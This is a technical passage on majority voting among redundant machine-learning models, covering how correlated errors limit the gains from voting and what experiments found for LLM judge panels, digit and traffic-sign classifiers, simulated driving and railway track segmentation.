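Even if better models do share a larger part of their errors, a pair of them can still fail together less often. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used a version of ALIGN with a final layer fitted to ImageNet's labels, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 84.7% and its error consistency with ResNet-50 rose from 0.37 to 0.47, but the share of pictures that both models got wrong fell from 13% to 11%. As a second channel, the fitted version gave less protection relative to its own accuracy, but a designer who looked only at error consistency would have chosen the pair that failed together more often.

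## How much does voting gain when errors are correlated?

Two models protect each other only on the inputs where they don't both fail. A two-out-of-three vote contains three such pairs, and it fails wherever at least two of the three versions fail. Adding up the overlaps of the three pairs counts the inputs on which all three fail three times instead of once, so the exact rule subtracts them twice:

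**vote failures = (1 and 2 fail) + (1 and 3 fail) + (2 and 3 fail) − 2 × (all three fail)**

This rule doesn't assume independence. Like Knight and Leveson's scoring, it counts an input as a failure even if the wrong versions give different answers.

A majority vote among three versions beats the best single version only if at least two versions fail on fewer inputs than the best version does. The vote corrects an error when only the best version is wrong, and introduces one when only the best version is right. On all other inputs, the vote is right whenever the best version is right and wrong whenever it is wrong, so voting helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

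### Three models that lost to one

An early test with trained models shows how easily a vote can spoil more than it repairs. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained three kinds of model to read handwritten digits: a small neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and a support vector machine (which draws boundaries between classes). All three learned from the same 60,000 examples. On 10,000 test digits, they made these errors:

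| Models that fail | Digits |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 109 |
| Random forest | 293 |
| Support vector machine | 296 |
| Network and forest | 82 |
| Network and vector machine | 73 |
| Forest and vector machine | 170 |
| All three | 66 |

The vote fails on 82 + 73 + 170 − 2 × 66 = 193 digits, so its accuracy is 98.07%, compared with 98.91% for the neural network alone. It corrects the 20 digits that only the network misreads, but gets wrong 104 that the network reads correctly and the other two misread. The formula for independent failures predicts about 15 failures, a thirteenth of the actual number.

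At least one of the three models was right on 99.34% of the digits, which is more than the network got right alone. But majority voting cannot detect when the minority answer is correct.

Voting among better-matched models still did not beat the best single model. A vote of three neural networks of different designs failed on 90 digits, while the best network alone failed on 89 (calculated from Machida's counts). On 2,520 pictures of Belgian traffic signs, the vote of the neural network, random forest and support vector machine failed 230 times, while the neural network alone failed 130 times. In another comparison, the simplest of three networks recognised all 45 stop signs, but the other two failed on the same two signs, so a majority vote would have failed on those as well.

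The models were small even for 2019, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes on these pictures. But the overlap rule is arithmetic, so it holds for any three versions. Machida also points out that voting is useful when nobody knows which model will do best in a new application. On the digits, the vote failed less often than the average model, which made 233 errors.

If the system could stop whenever the models disagreed, it would miss at most the 66 digits that all three misread, but it would stop on at least 373 others, or about one digit in 27.

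### Errors that strike all channels at once

Machida's counts describe three models on one test. To estimate what more voters would add, we need a statistical model of how the errors are shared. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) uses a simple one for repeated answers from a language model, and the same mathematics applies to separate versions.

Let every version fail with probability ε (epsilon). On a share ρ (rho) of occasions, a single outcome, right or wrong, applies to all versions. On the remaining occasions, they fail independently. The shared outcome is wrong with probability ε, and no vote can correct it. Three versions therefore fail as a group with probability

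**ρε + (1 − ρ)(3ε² − 2ε³)**

For ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, shared errors contribute 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the vote's failure probability, and independent errors contribute 0.7 × 0.028 = 0.0196. The total is about 0.050, half the failure probability of a single version. If all failures were independent, the vote would fail with probability 0.028.

More voters reduce only the independent part:

| Voters | All failures independent | 30% of outcomes shared |
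|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.032 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.030 |

The floor of ρε limits the improvement to a factor of 1/ρ, just as β limits it to 1/β for a hot standby. In this example, five voters already come close to the floor, so a designer who wants fewer failures has to reduce ε or ρ.

Two versions both fail with probability ρε + (1 − ρ)ε² = ε² + ρε(1 − ε). This is the formula for error consistency, with ρ in place of κ. So for two equally accurate versions, ρ is both their error consistency and the ordinary correlation between their failures, and testing the pair gives an estimate of it.

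### Why the pairwise correlation is not enough

A measured correlation between pairs of versions does not determine how often a majority vote fails, because that also depends on how often all three versions fail together. In the example, each version fails on 10% of inputs and each pair fails together on 3.7%. If all three pairs fail on the same inputs, the vote also fails on 3.7%. If no input makes all three versions fail, the vote fails on 11.1% and is worse than a single version. For a given pairwise correlation, a three-way vote fails least often when every input that makes two versions fail also makes the third fail. In the shared-outcome model, most joint failures involve all three versions, so its estimate of 5.0% is optimistic.

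According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a majority vote never fails more than twice as often as its members do on average, because at least half of them must be wrong for the vote to fail. With three voters, at least two of the three must be wrong, so the limit is one and a half times the average.

For a large number of voters, the outcome depends on how many inputs are hard enough to defeat more than half of them. Anchan and Sen show that, for an error rate below one half, a measured ε and ρ set only an upper bound on that share:

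**ρε(1 − ε) / [ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²]**

When the average error rate ε is 0.1 and the pairwise correlation ρ is 0.3, the upper bound on the share of inputs on which a very large majority vote fails is 14.4%. The true share can be anywhere from zero to almost 14.4%. Suppose slightly more than half of all possible versions fail on each of 14.4% of the inputs, and about 3% fail on each of the rest. A very large vote then fails on 14.4% of the inputs. If instead 45% of versions fail on each of 18% of the inputs, and about 2% fail on each of the rest, a very large vote almost never fails. The average error rate and the pairwise correlation are practically the same in both cases.

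Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs has the same dependence on hard inputs. A channel designer must therefore record which versions fail on each test input, because a table of pairwise correlations leaves out information needed to determine whether the vote works.

### The effective number of votes

Researchers who use panels of language models to grade or label other systems' output often summarise correlation as an effective number of votes. The idea is to ask how many independent votes would vary as much as the actual ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, state the underlying formula. If n voters each fail with probability ε, and r is the average correlation between their failures, the share of voters that fail has the variance

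**ε(1 − ε)/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]**

The second factor is 1 for independent voters. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number of votes, n / [1 + (n − 1)r]. With r = 0.3, nine voters are equivalent to 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent voters. Adding voters never raises this number above 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

The panels measured so far have very few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, each a combination of a language model and a prompt, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.49 among 13 judges on two collections of graded answers and 0.71 on a third. At those correlations, a panel of any size would have at most 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes respectively. The third collection's reference grades came from GPT-4, which may have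 made the judges look more alike.

The effective number describes how much the share of failing voters varies from input to input. It does not give the error rate of the vote. In the example with ε = 0.1 and r = 0.3, a very large panel has 3.3 effective votes. Three independent voters would have a failure rate of about 2.8%, but the panel's true rate could be near zero or near 14.4%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that the formula describes an average of errors rescaled to the same variance, which differs from the raw average when some judges err more often than others.

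The effective number also doesn't show whether a panel beats its best member. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any of them alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nearly the same effective size, made up of nine judges from seven model families, and found that it did not meaningfully outperform the best judge on any dataset. By the overlap rule, a panel beats its best judge when the other votes overturn more of that judge's errors than of its correct answers.

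### Twenty-eight language models

The most detailed measurements come from Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They gave 28 language models 1,557 items to approve or reject, four times each, and collected 174,384 votes. The items came from four tasks:

- 400 claims, each with a piece of evidence that supported or refuted it
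- 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, half with one planted arithmetic error
- 357 short programs, 157 with a small change that made them fail a test
- 400 answers to general questions, either true or a common misconception

In Li and Hai's model, each voter has a hidden score for each item. The score is the sum of a part that all voters share, such as how misleading the item is, and a part specific to that voter. Both parts follow a bell curve, and the voter is wrong if the score exceeds a cutoff. The latent correlation, written ρ_L here, is the fraction of the score's variance that comes from the shared part.

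Asking the same model again with some randomness in its answers gave a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three such answers reduced the measured loss by only 0.001. For openly available models from different families, the correlation averaged 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. A panel of different models is therefore better than one model asked repeatedly, but the models still share most of the causes of their errors.

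Li and Hai found that belonging to the same family made no clear difference after they controlled for ability and task. In *SynthAVE*, however, judges from the same family were more alike (0.53, against 0.34 across families), and the leaderboard studies found the same for models from the same company.

With very many voters, the private parts of the scores cancel out, and the majority is wrong whenever the shared part alone exceeds the cutoff. If each voter is right with probability p, where p is above one half, this happens with probability

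**Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ_L)**

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84. With ρ_L = 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives 1.09, and Φ(−1.09) is about 0.14. A majority vote among an unlimited number of voters would still be wrong on 14% of items, compared with 20% for a single voter. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same error floor in a study of how to choose models for a panel.

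Pairs of models vary widely around the average. Across the middle 90% of the measured correlations between families, the floor ranges from about 4% to 18%.

The latent correlation is a different quantity from the ρ of the shared-outcome model. It relates the hidden scores, and ρ relates the failures themselves. When voters are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of only about 0.37. Even after this conversion, the two models predict different results, as these calculated failure rates show:

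| | Independent | Shared outcomes (ρ = 0.37) | Shared hidden score (ρ_L = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two voters both wrong | 4% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Vote of three | 10.4% | 14.0% | 17.0% |
| Unlimited voters | 0% | 7.4% | 13.9% |

In the shared-outcome model, voters either all fail together on an item or fail independently. With a shared score, there are also items that, say, 60% of voters get wrong. A small panel sometimes gets such an item right by luck, but a large one almost never does.

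As the formula suggests, adding voters to the real panels reduced the loss slowly, and in one case increased it. Going from 3 voters to 25 lowered the loss in fact-checking from 0.245 to 0.194. In mathematics, where many of the smaller models did little better than chance, it raised the loss from 0.895 to 0.921.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the error correlation among eleven openly available models, clearly in three of the four tasks. Among eight commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Li and Hai could not detect a reduction in the two tasks they could measure. The commercial comparison used few pairs and would have missed a moderate change, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

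These correlations are also hard to estimate for good detectors. A model that approves or rejects nearly everything makes too few errors of one type to compare, so Li and Hai had to exclude pairs with such a model from their averages.

### When to act on fewer than half the votes

A majority vote treats a false alarm and a missed hazard as equally bad, even though on a railway missing a person on the track may kill them and an unnecessary stop delays the train by minutes. A designer can instead choose how many channels must report a hazard before the system acts. The fail-safe pair applies the same idea by stopping on any disagreement.

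The best threshold depends on a cost ratio:

**(frequency of hazards × cost of a miss) / (frequency of clear cases × cost of a false alarm)**

The loss to minimise is the share of clear cases that raise a false alarm, plus the share of hazards missed multiplied by a weight. That weight is the number of hazards per clear case times how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If there is one hazard for every thousand clear cases, and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the weight is 10. A majority rule can therefore be justified when hazards are rare, even if each miss is very harmful, but can be the wrong choice when they are frequent.

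Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of hazards and give a false alarm on 5% of clear cases. The table compares independent errors with a case where the detectors share 60% of outcomes when a hazard is present and 10% when the track is clear. The cost ratio is 10.

| Stop if a hazard is reported by | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Loss | Misses, shared | False alarms, shared | Loss |
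|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.15 | 6.0% | 13.3% | 0.74 |
| At least two | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.29 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 0.72 |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 2.71 | 16.8% | 0.5% | 1.69 |

With independent errors, stopping on a single report is clearly best, because one detector usually catches what the others miss. With shared errors, all three tend to miss the same hazards, so stopping on a single report catches few extra hazards but still produces nearly all of its false alarms, and requiring two reports becomes slightly better. If the detectors shared outcomes equally often for hazards and clear cases, the choice between the rules would not change, because the extra hazards caught and the extra false alarms would shrink by the same proportion.

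Li and Hai tested whether such calculations work on real votes. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items, chose a threshold for each panel, and measured the loss on the other half. They averaged over five cost ratios from 0.25 to 4 and multiplied the loss by 100:

| How the threshold was chosen | Loss |
|---|---|
| Majority, regardless of cost | 60.25 |
| Lowest cost, assuming independence | 52.50 |
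| Lowest cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

The total reduction was about 16%, and four fifths of it came from taking costs into account. Modelling the correlations added 1.73 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 2.33. It also changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, though many of these changes cannot have mattered much.

Assuming independence did only modest harm to the choice of threshold, but more to predictions of the size of the loss. On the held-out items, the model with correlations accounted for 96.7% of the variation in loss, compared with 84.0% for the model without them. A designer who assumes independence may therefore pick a reasonable rule and still badly underestimate how often it fails.

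Choosing the threshold reduced the loss by only about 2% for panels made by asking one model repeatedly, compared with 20% for panels that included different models. When the votes are nearly always unanimous, changing the threshold rarely changes the output.

The study's cost ratios go no higher than 4, and its held-out items come from the same four collections as the rest. A system for which avoiding misses matters more than almost anything else would use a much higher ratio. The result would then depend on rare hazards that several detectors miss together, and the study provides little evidence about those.

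Correlation can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a near-unanimous one. If models share errors more strongly on bad items than on good ones, complete agreement may come from a shared error. Li and Hai calculate an example with nine voters, each of whom approves 75% of good items and 25% of bad ones, in which approval by eight is stronger evidence that an item is good than approval by all nine. On a train, nine reports of a clear track might mean that the track is clear, or that fog has hidden an obstacle from every camera.

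### Giving better versions more weight

A voter can also give some versions more weight than others. For a yes-or-no decision with independent errors, the best weight for a version that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) restates this result, which is due to Nitzan and Paroush. A version that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one that is right 99% of the time gets 4.6, and one that is right half the time gets zero. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that if all versions are equally accurate, weighting them this way is equivalent to a simple majority vote.

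With three versions, a weighted vote on a yes-or-no decision can differ from a majority vote only if one version outweighs the other two together. If those two are each right 90% of the time, the third must be right more than 98.8% of the time to outweigh them.

Such weights ignore the correlation between errors, as Machida's digits show. Based on accuracy, the neural network gets a weight of 4.5 and the forest and the vector machine get 3.5 each, so those two together outvote the network. But the network is right on 104 of the test digits where both of the others fail, and wrong on only 20 where both are right. The weights treat the errors of the forest and the vector machine as independent, although the two failed together on 170 digits, about twenty times as often as independence predicts. A rule based on the joint counts would follow the network whenever the other two agreed against it,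 which in effect means using the network alone.

Weighting can still help when versions differ greatly in quality. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, tested a similar rule on the twenty NASA aerospace programs. Their voter uses each program's record to calculate which output is most likely to be correct, and it breaks ties in favour of the more reliable program. The calculation assumes independent failures, and these programs often failed together, but the voter still did better than majority voting and the other methods they compared.

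The twenty programs were deliberately used before acceptance testing, when failures were common. Six failed on more than half of the inputs, while the best two failed on less than 1%. A majority vote counts all of them equally, so weighting votes by each program's reliability record helps a lot in this case. Programs that had all passed a demanding test would be closer in quality, so weighting would gain less.

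The weights also have to come from tests that resemble operation. A camera model given a high weight for its daylight results may be the worst of the three at night, when the voter would still favour it. A designer could keep separate weights for day and night, but each set needs its own test data, with enough failures to estimate the weights.

Yang and colleagues compare the models' reasoning instead of counting their votes. Their system arranges the written reasoning of several language models as a tree, finds the points where it diverges, and uses another model to judge the evidence for each branch. This improved accuracy over majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority right, it recovered the right answer in 65% of cases. The method works only if at least one model is right and the judge doesn't share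 the majority's mistake. It also needs written reasoning, so it can't be applied to image classifiers that output only a label.

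## Does voting make machine perception safer in vehicles and trains?

In driving simulations, voting among three perception models prevented every collision when one model had damaged parameters. The measured gains are small against errors that all the models learned in training, and a plain majority vote has often done worse than the best single model. Perception software turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as the path of the track or the meaning of a sign.

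### Several models, several inputs

In N-version machine learning for perception, designers can give one camera image to several different models, which guards against a weakness that only one model has. They can also run one model on several inputs, for example from two cameras, which guards against glare or mud on one lens. Giving each of several different models its own input guards against both problems but costs more.

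The experiments below all gave several models the same input, so they measure the effect of using different models but not any benefit from separate sensors.

### Matching boxes and pixels before a vote

A sign classifier outputs a label, such as "speed limit 60", which a voter can compare directly with the labels from other classifiers. An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds, and two detectors rarely draw exactly the same box, so the voter first has to match the boxes that refer to the same object.

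Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, counted two boxes as matching if they had the same label and an intersection over union above 0.8. Intersection over union is the area both boxes cover divided by the area at least one covers. If two boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally high, and one lies 10 pixels to the right of the other, the value is 90/110, or 0.82, so they match. For a distant car only 20 pixels wide, a shift of 3 pixels gives 17/23, or 0.74, so the boxes don't match. At this threshold, detectors that have all found a distant car can still leave the voter without a majority.

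For image regions, the voter can work pixel by pixel. If at least two of three networks label a pixel as track, the combined image shows track there. If each network gets a different patch of the image wrong, the vote can correct all three patches.

Models that output a probability for each label also allow soft voting, in which the voter adds up the probabilities instead of counting votes. Suppose one network gives 90% to a speed limit of 30 and 10% to 80, while the other two give 40% and 45% to 30 and the rest to 80. A majority vote chooses 80, but soft voting chooses 30, by 1.75 to 1.25. Soft voting makes better use of a network whose high confidence is justified, but it also gives more influence to one that is confidently wrong.

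### One damaged model

Wen and colleagues tested voting in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their car followed another vehicle along a single-lane road, using three sizes of the same object detector, YOLOv5. To imitate memory errors or an attack, they overwrote parameters in copies of these detectors with random values, and the damage lasted for the whole run. They ran each combination ten times:

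| Detectors in the car | Runs with a collision, out of ten |
|---|---|
| One intact | 0 |
| One damaged | 9 |
| Two intact | 0 |
| One intact, one damaged | 6 or 7, depending on the detectors |
| Three intact | 0 |
| Two intact, one damaged | 0 |
| One intact, two damaged | 5 or 7, depending on the detectors |
| Three damaged | 8 |

When one of three detectors was damaged, voting among them fully masked the damage. But an intact detector never caused a collision on its own, so the experiment cannot show whether voting would correct errors learned in training.

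The pairs with one damaged detector did badly because the voter gave no output when the detectors disagreed, so the car kept its speed and often ran into the vehicle ahead. In the fail-safe pair that Bishop describes, disagreement instead triggers the safe action. A car that braked on disagreement might have avoided some of these collisions, but it would sometimes have braked unnecessarily.

Even with two of its three detectors damaged, the car crashed less often than when it relied on a single damaged detector, and the first collision came later. This is probably because random damage makes each detector wrong in a different way, so the damaged ones seldom agree on a false object. Detectors that learned their errors from the same data would make more similar mistakes and could outvote the intact one.

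### Restoring damaged models

Voting protects less as damage accumulates. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, therefore added periodic restoration, which they call rejuvenation. At fixed intervals, the system reloads one model from a protected copy, even if the model shows no sign of damage, because a compromised model may still produce outputs on time. A model that stops producing outputs is easy to notice, and the system reloads it first.

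They simulated eight routes on four maps. Each route had five runs with periodic restoration and five without, and each run lasted about 30 seconds. Another model became damaged every 8 seconds on average, and restoration began every 3 seconds and took about half a second. The car collided in 33 of the 40 runs without periodic restoration and in none of the 40 with it. On one route they also tried longer intervals between restorations. The car collided in none of the five runs at 3 seconds, one at 5 seconds, two at 7 and three at 9.

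Both sets of runs used three models and a vote, so the difference between them measures the effect of restoration rather than voting. A single model with regular restoration might also have done well, but the simulation did not include one. The simulated system also had some help choosing which model to reload, because it gave damaged models priority with a probability of two thirds. If one of the three models were damaged, a random choice would find it only one time in three. In a real car, the voter could supply part of this information by recording which model keeps disagreeing with the others.

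The 40 collision-free runs total about 20 minutes of driving. They show that restoration works under very frequent damage, but the true collision rate could be as high as about 7% per run, at 95% confidence.

The paper's reliability calculation suggests that restoration alone can improve accuracy. Wen and colleagues trained three networks on photographs of German traffic signs. They assumed that an intact network becomes damaged after 1,523 seconds on average, then gives poor answers for another 1,523 seconds before it stops and the system reloads it. Under these assumptions, a single network would be damaged half the time and read 84.8% of signs correctly. If the system reloaded it every 300 seconds, it would be damaged about a tenth of the time and read 92.0% correctly.

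The same calculation gives 95.3% for three networks with restoration and 96.7% for two. Wen and colleagues conclude that two versions can be more reliable than three if the voter may skip a decision. But with two intact networks, the voter skips about 8% of signs, and the calculation doesn't count these as failures. A skipped sign may be harmless if the voter can decide on the next image, but in the 2024 simulation, skipped decisions led to collisions.

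The figures for three networks also contain an error. Wen and colleagues measured how much the networks' errors overlap, and their value of 0.37 is about seven times what independent errors would give. At that overlap, two networks fail together on about 2.3% of signs, so a two-out-of-three vote must fail at least that often, but the formula for three intact networks gives a failure rate of 1.1%. It also gives a better result for three damaged networks (92.7% correct) than for two intact networks and one damaged one (88.2%). The formula appears to contain an extra factor, the error rate of a single network. Without that factor, the vote would fail on about 5.3% of signs, while AlexNet, the best of the three networks, fails on 4.0%. The comparison between two and three versions is therefore unreliable, but the result for a single network does not depend on this formula.

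Reloading a model's parameters restores the values set in training, so it repairs flipped bits and tampering but not errors learned in training. An attacker who exploited a software flaw once can also exploit it again after the reload, unless the system loads a different version instead, as Wen and colleagues suggest.

### Faulty training data

In an early test of whether a vote helps against errors in the training data, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, trained seven networks of different designs on the same deliberately corrupted data. They repeated some examples, removed some, or gave some a random wrong label. For German traffic signs, the results were:

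| Training data | Majority vote of seven | Best single network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.40% | 94.74% |
| 30% repeated | 92.02% | 93.21% |
| 30% removed | 88.26% | 86.43% |
| 30% with wrong labels | 91.61% | 89.02% |

The best network is a demanding benchmark, and the vote beat it only when the data were badly damaged. On ordinary pictures of animals and vehicles with 30% of the labels wrong, the vote had a larger advantage, 79.93% against 72.69%, but it lost again on the unaltered data.

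Random errors in training labels are a favourable case for voting, because networks that learn from them tend to make different mistakes. In one example with 30% wrong labels, four of the seven networks still recognised a 70 km/h sign, enough for a majority. With 50% wrong labels, four networks were wrong, but each named a different sign, so the voter could at least detect the disagreement. Consistently wrong labels would have been a harder test.

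Chan and colleagues measured how widely the networks' answers were spread, rather than the correlation between their errors, on a scale from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for the widest spread. When the networks learned signs from data with 30% wrong labels, the average spread was 0.07 when the majority was right and 0.35 when it was not. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning of an error, but an average can hide a few unanimous mistakes, which are the most dangerous kind.

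### Votes weighted by hazard

Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 is more dangerous than confusing two warning signs. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) weighted the networks' votes to account for this difference. They classed every possible confusion as harmless, minor or serious, and gave these classes 0, 1 and 10 points respectively. A network's risk score is its average number of points per image, and its weight in the vote is inversely proportional to that score.

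Their three networks learned from the same training pictures and received the same test pictures. Gao and colleagues used half of the 12,630 test pictures to set the weights and the other half to compare the votes:

| | Accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network (EfficientNetB0) | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
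| Soft vote, weighted by hazard | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

The majority vote again did worse than the best network, partly because Gao and colleagues used the answer of AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, when all three disagreed. The hazard-weighted soft vote beat the best network on every measure, but it made only six fewer serious errors in 6,315 pictures. When they divided the pictures at random a second time, the difference shrank to two (14 serious errors against 16). Gao and colleagues did not report how often the networks failed together, so the gain for a different set of networks is hard to predict.

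The points are also based on a judgement about harm rather than a measurement of it. Under the scheme, misreading a limit of 120 as 60 is as serious as misreading 60 as 120, although the first error makes a car drive too slowly and the second makes it drive too fast. Assigning the points differently would give different weights, and perhaps a different best network.

### Attacks on the image

Gao and colleagues also tested the votes on adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has slightly changed to mislead a network. Their stronger attack, projected gradient descent, adjusts the pixels in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. In the milder version of this attack, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 46.9%, while the hazard-weighted soft vote reached 62.2%.

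Gao and colleagues use AlexNet as the single-network baseline, which makes the gain look larger than it is. VGG16, the most accurate single network under this attack, scored 56.8%, so the gain over the best network is about 5 points instead of 15.

The soft vote's gain in accuracy under attack may be even smaller, at 1.5 points. Gao and colleagues also report a weighted vote that uses only the labels, not the probabilities. In their original test, EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573 in this vote, more than the other two networks together, so its answer always won. The weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 also had identical results on the unaltered pictures for the attack test, which suggests that the network still decided every vote. Under attack, however, the weighted vote scored 60.7%, while EfficientNetB0 tested alone scored 55.5%, probably because the two tests used different attacked images.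 If so, the soft vote's 62.2% should be compared with 60.7%. Serious errors fell from 62 to 48, which is more useful than the small gain in accuracy.

All three networks lost about 40 points or more to the attack, and the vote lost 36. An attack on the image reaches every model that receives the image, whereas if an attack corrupts one model's memory, the other models can outvote it. Restoring the models from a clean copy would not help, because the fault is in the input.

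### Three networks on the railway

To detect obstacles, a train's vision system must first identify which part of the image shows the train's own track. *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests three networks on this task. The networks had different designs but used the same camera images and training data, which came from a public railway collection and recordings of the Nordland line in Norway. All 2,328 test images also came from the Nordland recordings.

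Maximum confidence voting, one of two ways of combining the networks that the study compared, takes the whole prediction of the network with the highest confidence, so its output can't be better than the best of the three predictions. It chose the best prediction for 57% of the images and the worst for about 10%. In one dark tunnel image, a network detected no track with complete confidence, so its empty prediction became the output even though the other two networks had detected parts of the track.

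Pixel majority voting did better, matching the true track more closely than the best of the three networks for 32% of the images and more closely than the middle one for almost 85%. It did worse than all three for only 13 images, each time by a very small margin. The best network here means the best for each image, which nobody could pick in advance, so this is a harder standard than the network with the best average. But the percentages don't measure how much better the vote was, and for two of the networks more than half of the predictions already overlapped the true track by over 98%.

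Disagreement between the networks can also serve as a warning. The system multiplies the confidence of the combined prediction by the average overlap between pairs of networks. Suppose the confidence is 0.95 and the three overlaps are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average overlap is 0.5, so the adjusted confidence is about 0.48. This is below the chosen threshold of 0.56, so the train should slow down or stop. The adjustment is an improvement because the individual networks seldom reported a confidence below 0.5, even for very poor predictions. But if all three networks mark the same wrong track, their overlap is high and the warning fails. The study did not measure how often their errors coincide.

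The threshold of 0.56 is the point where the curve for prediction quality crosses the curve for the share of images the system accepts. This is a convenient compromise, but it does not reflect how harmful following a wrong track is compared with stopping. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same images on which they reported the results, so it may work less well on new ones.

### From images to harm on the road

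A better score on images does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. A car approaching a sign photographs it many times, and a single misreading may have no effect if the system waits until several images give the same reading. But if dirt on the sign causes the error, most of the images will show the dirt, and waiting won't help. The sign studies score each picture separately, so their results don't distinguish these cases. The railway researchers note a similar problem with overlap as a measure. Safety depends on how far the predicted track lies from the real one, and in the distance, where the track covers few pixels, a dangerous error may barely change the overlap score.

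The CARLA studies count collisions, which are much closer to the harm. But they count only collisions between vehicles, and the researchers introduced the faults themselves. A simulation with pedestrians, snow or unusual vehicles, in which an intact detector sometimes fails, would better test whether voting protects against learned errors.

Three models also need more computing time, which neither the driving studies nor the railway study measured. If each model takes 30 milliseconds per image, running three on one processor takes 90 milliseconds. A car at 108 km/h travels 2.7 metres in that time, compared with 0.9 metres while a single model runs. Using three processors avoids most of the extra delay, but the voter still has to wait for the outputs it needs, and the hardware costs more and uses more power. Wen and colleagues suggest running fewer models at a time or processing fewer images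 per second, but the first reduces redundancy and the second makes the car slower to detect hazards.

Restoring a model also takes it out of service while it reloads. In the simulation, one of the three models was reloading about a sixth of the time, and the car then received output only if the other two agreed.

Sha argued that a fixed budget for a program is better spent on one good version, and the same argument applies to perception models. The computing power for three small models could run one larger model, which might make fewer learned errors than the three voting together. But the car would have no protection if a memory error or an attack damaged that one model.

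## How can redundant channels be made to fail differently?

To make redundant channels fail differently, a designer has to remove the causes of failure they share. The table lists six changes that do this, roughly in order of how much each removes. Each row keeps the differences introduced in the rows above it.

| What differs | Shared causes this removes | Shared causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
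| Random seed (starting values and order of examples in training) | Quirks of a single training run | Architecture, data, sensor, specification |
| Architecture | Weaknesses of one network design | Data, sensor, specification |
| Training data | Gaps and labelling errors in one dataset | Sensor, inputs that are hard for any model, specification |
| Sensor (a second one of the same kind) | A broken or dirty camera | Darkness, fog, glare, specification |
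| Physical principle | Conditions that defeat one kind of sensing | Conditions that defeat both kinds, specification |
| Function | Mistakes in the requirements for one way of protecting the system | A hazard that nobody thought of, shared power or brakes |

The changes listed in the early rows bring modest gains. Among the image models that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared, changing the seed or architecture altered the errors less than changing both the training data and the objective.

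Switching one channel to a different type of model can even increase the overlap between the channels' errors. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) paired a random forest with a program that looks up the most similar past cases, then replaced that program with a support vector machine. The replacement lowered the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.61 to 0.52 on records of network attacks, but raised it from 0.28 to 0.70 on hospital records.

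Redundant channels usually share a specification unless they perform different functions. Testing is less effective at removing specification faults than coding faults. In one of the reactor-protection experiments that Bishop reviews, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. For a trained model, the specification includes the labelling rules, so two companies that collect separate pictures but follow the same rules can still build the same error into their models. Writing two specifications could help, but Bishop warns that they may not be equivalent.

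Channels that perform different functions do not need to share a detailed specification. Nuclear engineers let one channel shut down the reactor when the temperature is too high, and another when the coolant pressure or flow is wrong. A mistake in the temperature limit then does not affect the second channel. In the Canadian CANDU reactors, two different computer systems each trigger their own shutdown mechanism, so no voter has to combine their outputs. Bishop prefers this kind of diversity where it is available, but sees less room for it in railway interlocking, where separately written programs remain a reasonable choice because engineers know the requirements well.

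### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

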